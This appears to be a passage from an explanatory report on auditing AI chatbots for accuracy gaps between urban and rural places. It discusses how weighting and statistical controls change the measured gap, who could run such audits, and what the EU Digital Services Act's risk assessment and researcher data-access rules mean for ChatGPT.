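The size of a gap depends on whether each county counts equally or in proportion to its population. Suppose a model is 85 per cent accurate for urban counties, 75 per cent for the larger rural counties and 55 per cent for the other rural counties. If the larger ones make up a third of rural counties but have three quarters of the rural population, the gap between urban and rural accuracy is about 23 percentage points when counties count equally and 15 points when they are weighted by population.

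Rural accuracy is 70 per cent when every person counts equally, with a gap of 15 points, but about 62 per cent when every county counts equally, with a gap of 23 points. Weighting by person shows the service a typical rural resident gets, while weighting by county shows how well the model covers places regardless of their population. The county-weighted figure matters to a county government because even the smallest county has its own clinic, roads and election office.

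A third option is to weight by the number of questions people ask. But rural residents use AI less than people in large urban areas, and some may have stopped asking because the answers were poor, so these weights would make bad answers about rural places count for less.

### Controls that remove the gap

Rural counties differ from urban ones in many ways, so auditors will want to know how much of an accuracy gap remains after controlling for other differences. Some controls are straightforward. Comparisons of rich and poor counties should account for differences between states, because most counties with long-term high poverty are in the South. Asking the same questions about every county controls for differences in subject.

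Text footprint is a more difficult case. Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate about well-documented counties and 55 per cent accurate about sparsely documented ones, whether they are urban or rural. Suppose also that four fifths of urban counties are well documented, but only one fifth of rural counties are. The model would then average 75 per cent on urban counties and 60 per cent on rural ones, a gap of 15 points.

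A regression that controls for how much text exists about each place would estimate the effect of being rural at zero, even though rural residents get worse answers on average. Being rural probably lowers accuracy mainly because rural places are thinly documented, so controlling for documentation removes the effect the audit is meant to measure.

An audit should therefore publish the simple gap first, which Chen and colleagues did not do for rich and poor neighbourhoods. It should then show how much of that gap disappears after controlling for text footprint.

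How much of the gap disappears also depends on how well the auditors measured each place's documentation. A crude count of web pages will capture only part of the difference in documentation, and the rest will look like an effect of rurality, poverty or race.

### Who could run an audit?

Universities, newspapers and county governments could all run an audit of this kind, since anyone can question a chatbot without permission. *The Washington Post* has already requested voter guides for every US county. The main obstacles are the cost of establishing the correct answers and the lack of access to the questions people really ask.

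Developers have those questions, but almost everything the public knows about accuracy by place comes from outside researchers. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), which describes a system for interpreting place names in searches for people, acknowledges with unusual frankness that its overall scores don't establish equal performance across regions and languages. It recommends reporting three things before anyone claims parity: results for each combination of region and language, results for places with few people, and how often the system wrongly widens a search to a larger area. A chatbot developer could publish the same figures.

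A government agency that buys a chatbot has more influence over the vendor than an outside researcher does. A state could make the contract conditional on the vendor reporting how accurately the chatbot answers questions about each county. The state could supply the correct answers, since counties already know facts such as their clinics' opening hours.

### Europe's Digital Services Act

European Union law now gives regulators and researchers some power over ChatGPT. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service to receive this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated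 as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, and its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply.

The Act, as published by the Council of the EU, requires such services to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include negative effects on elections, public health, non-discrimination and the freedom to receive information. The assessment must also consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects". The company must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds.

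Wrong voting rules for one region would fit this list fairly well, but wrong hours for a village clinic would be harder to fit unless such errors were common enough to affect public health. The Act doesn't require OpenAI to publish separate accuracy figures for rural and urban areas. It does require accuracy figures for each official language, but only for the tools that large platforms use to moderate content.

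An independent auditor must check the company's compliance every year, at the company's expense. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and after anything less than "positive" the company has a month to explain what it will do. The audit tests whether the company has met its legal duties, so OpenAI could probably get a positive opinion without measuring any gaps between places.

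The company has to publish its risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. If the first audit takes most of 2027, the public might not see either document until early 2028. Other services took about as long. The first 19 published their reports covering 2023 and 2024 in late 2024, according to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

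Reports from other services give little reason to expect detailed figures. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society networks, reviewed the second round of reports and found no baseline measurements or measurable outcomes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies' measures work. A similar assessment of ChatGPT might mention regional differences without giving numbers.

How much of ChatGPT the Act covers is also uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, the Act would cover answers with live search but not closed-book answers, which would make it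 hard to use the Act to test whether search narrows the gap.

### Access for researchers

The Act's rules on data access may be its most useful part for an auditor. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two forms of access. Under one, researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already public on a service's interface. This works well for social media posts, but most chatbot answers are visible only to the person who asked, so it may add little to what auditors can collect by asking questions themselves.

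"Vetted" researchers can also request non-public data. They must belong to a research institution, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator normally decides within 80 working days whether to pass the request to the company. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

A French team could, for example, ask for anonymised totals of how often people in each region ask about local services, and how often ChatGPT's search returns a page from the right municipality. This would provide realistic questions and show where searches fail, neither of which outsiders can see now. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed. A company can object, for instance because the data doesn't exist, but commercial concerns alone don't justify an automatic refusal.

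Nobody has yet tested these rules on ChatGPT, whose duties under them have not begun. The closest precedent is a study by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which Vermeulen and Lemoine report is using vetted access to examine whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

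The research must also concern systemic risks within the EU. A request about villages in Spain or regions of France could qualify, but one about counties in Montana would not. American auditors would have to rely on their own questions or on developers willing to share data.
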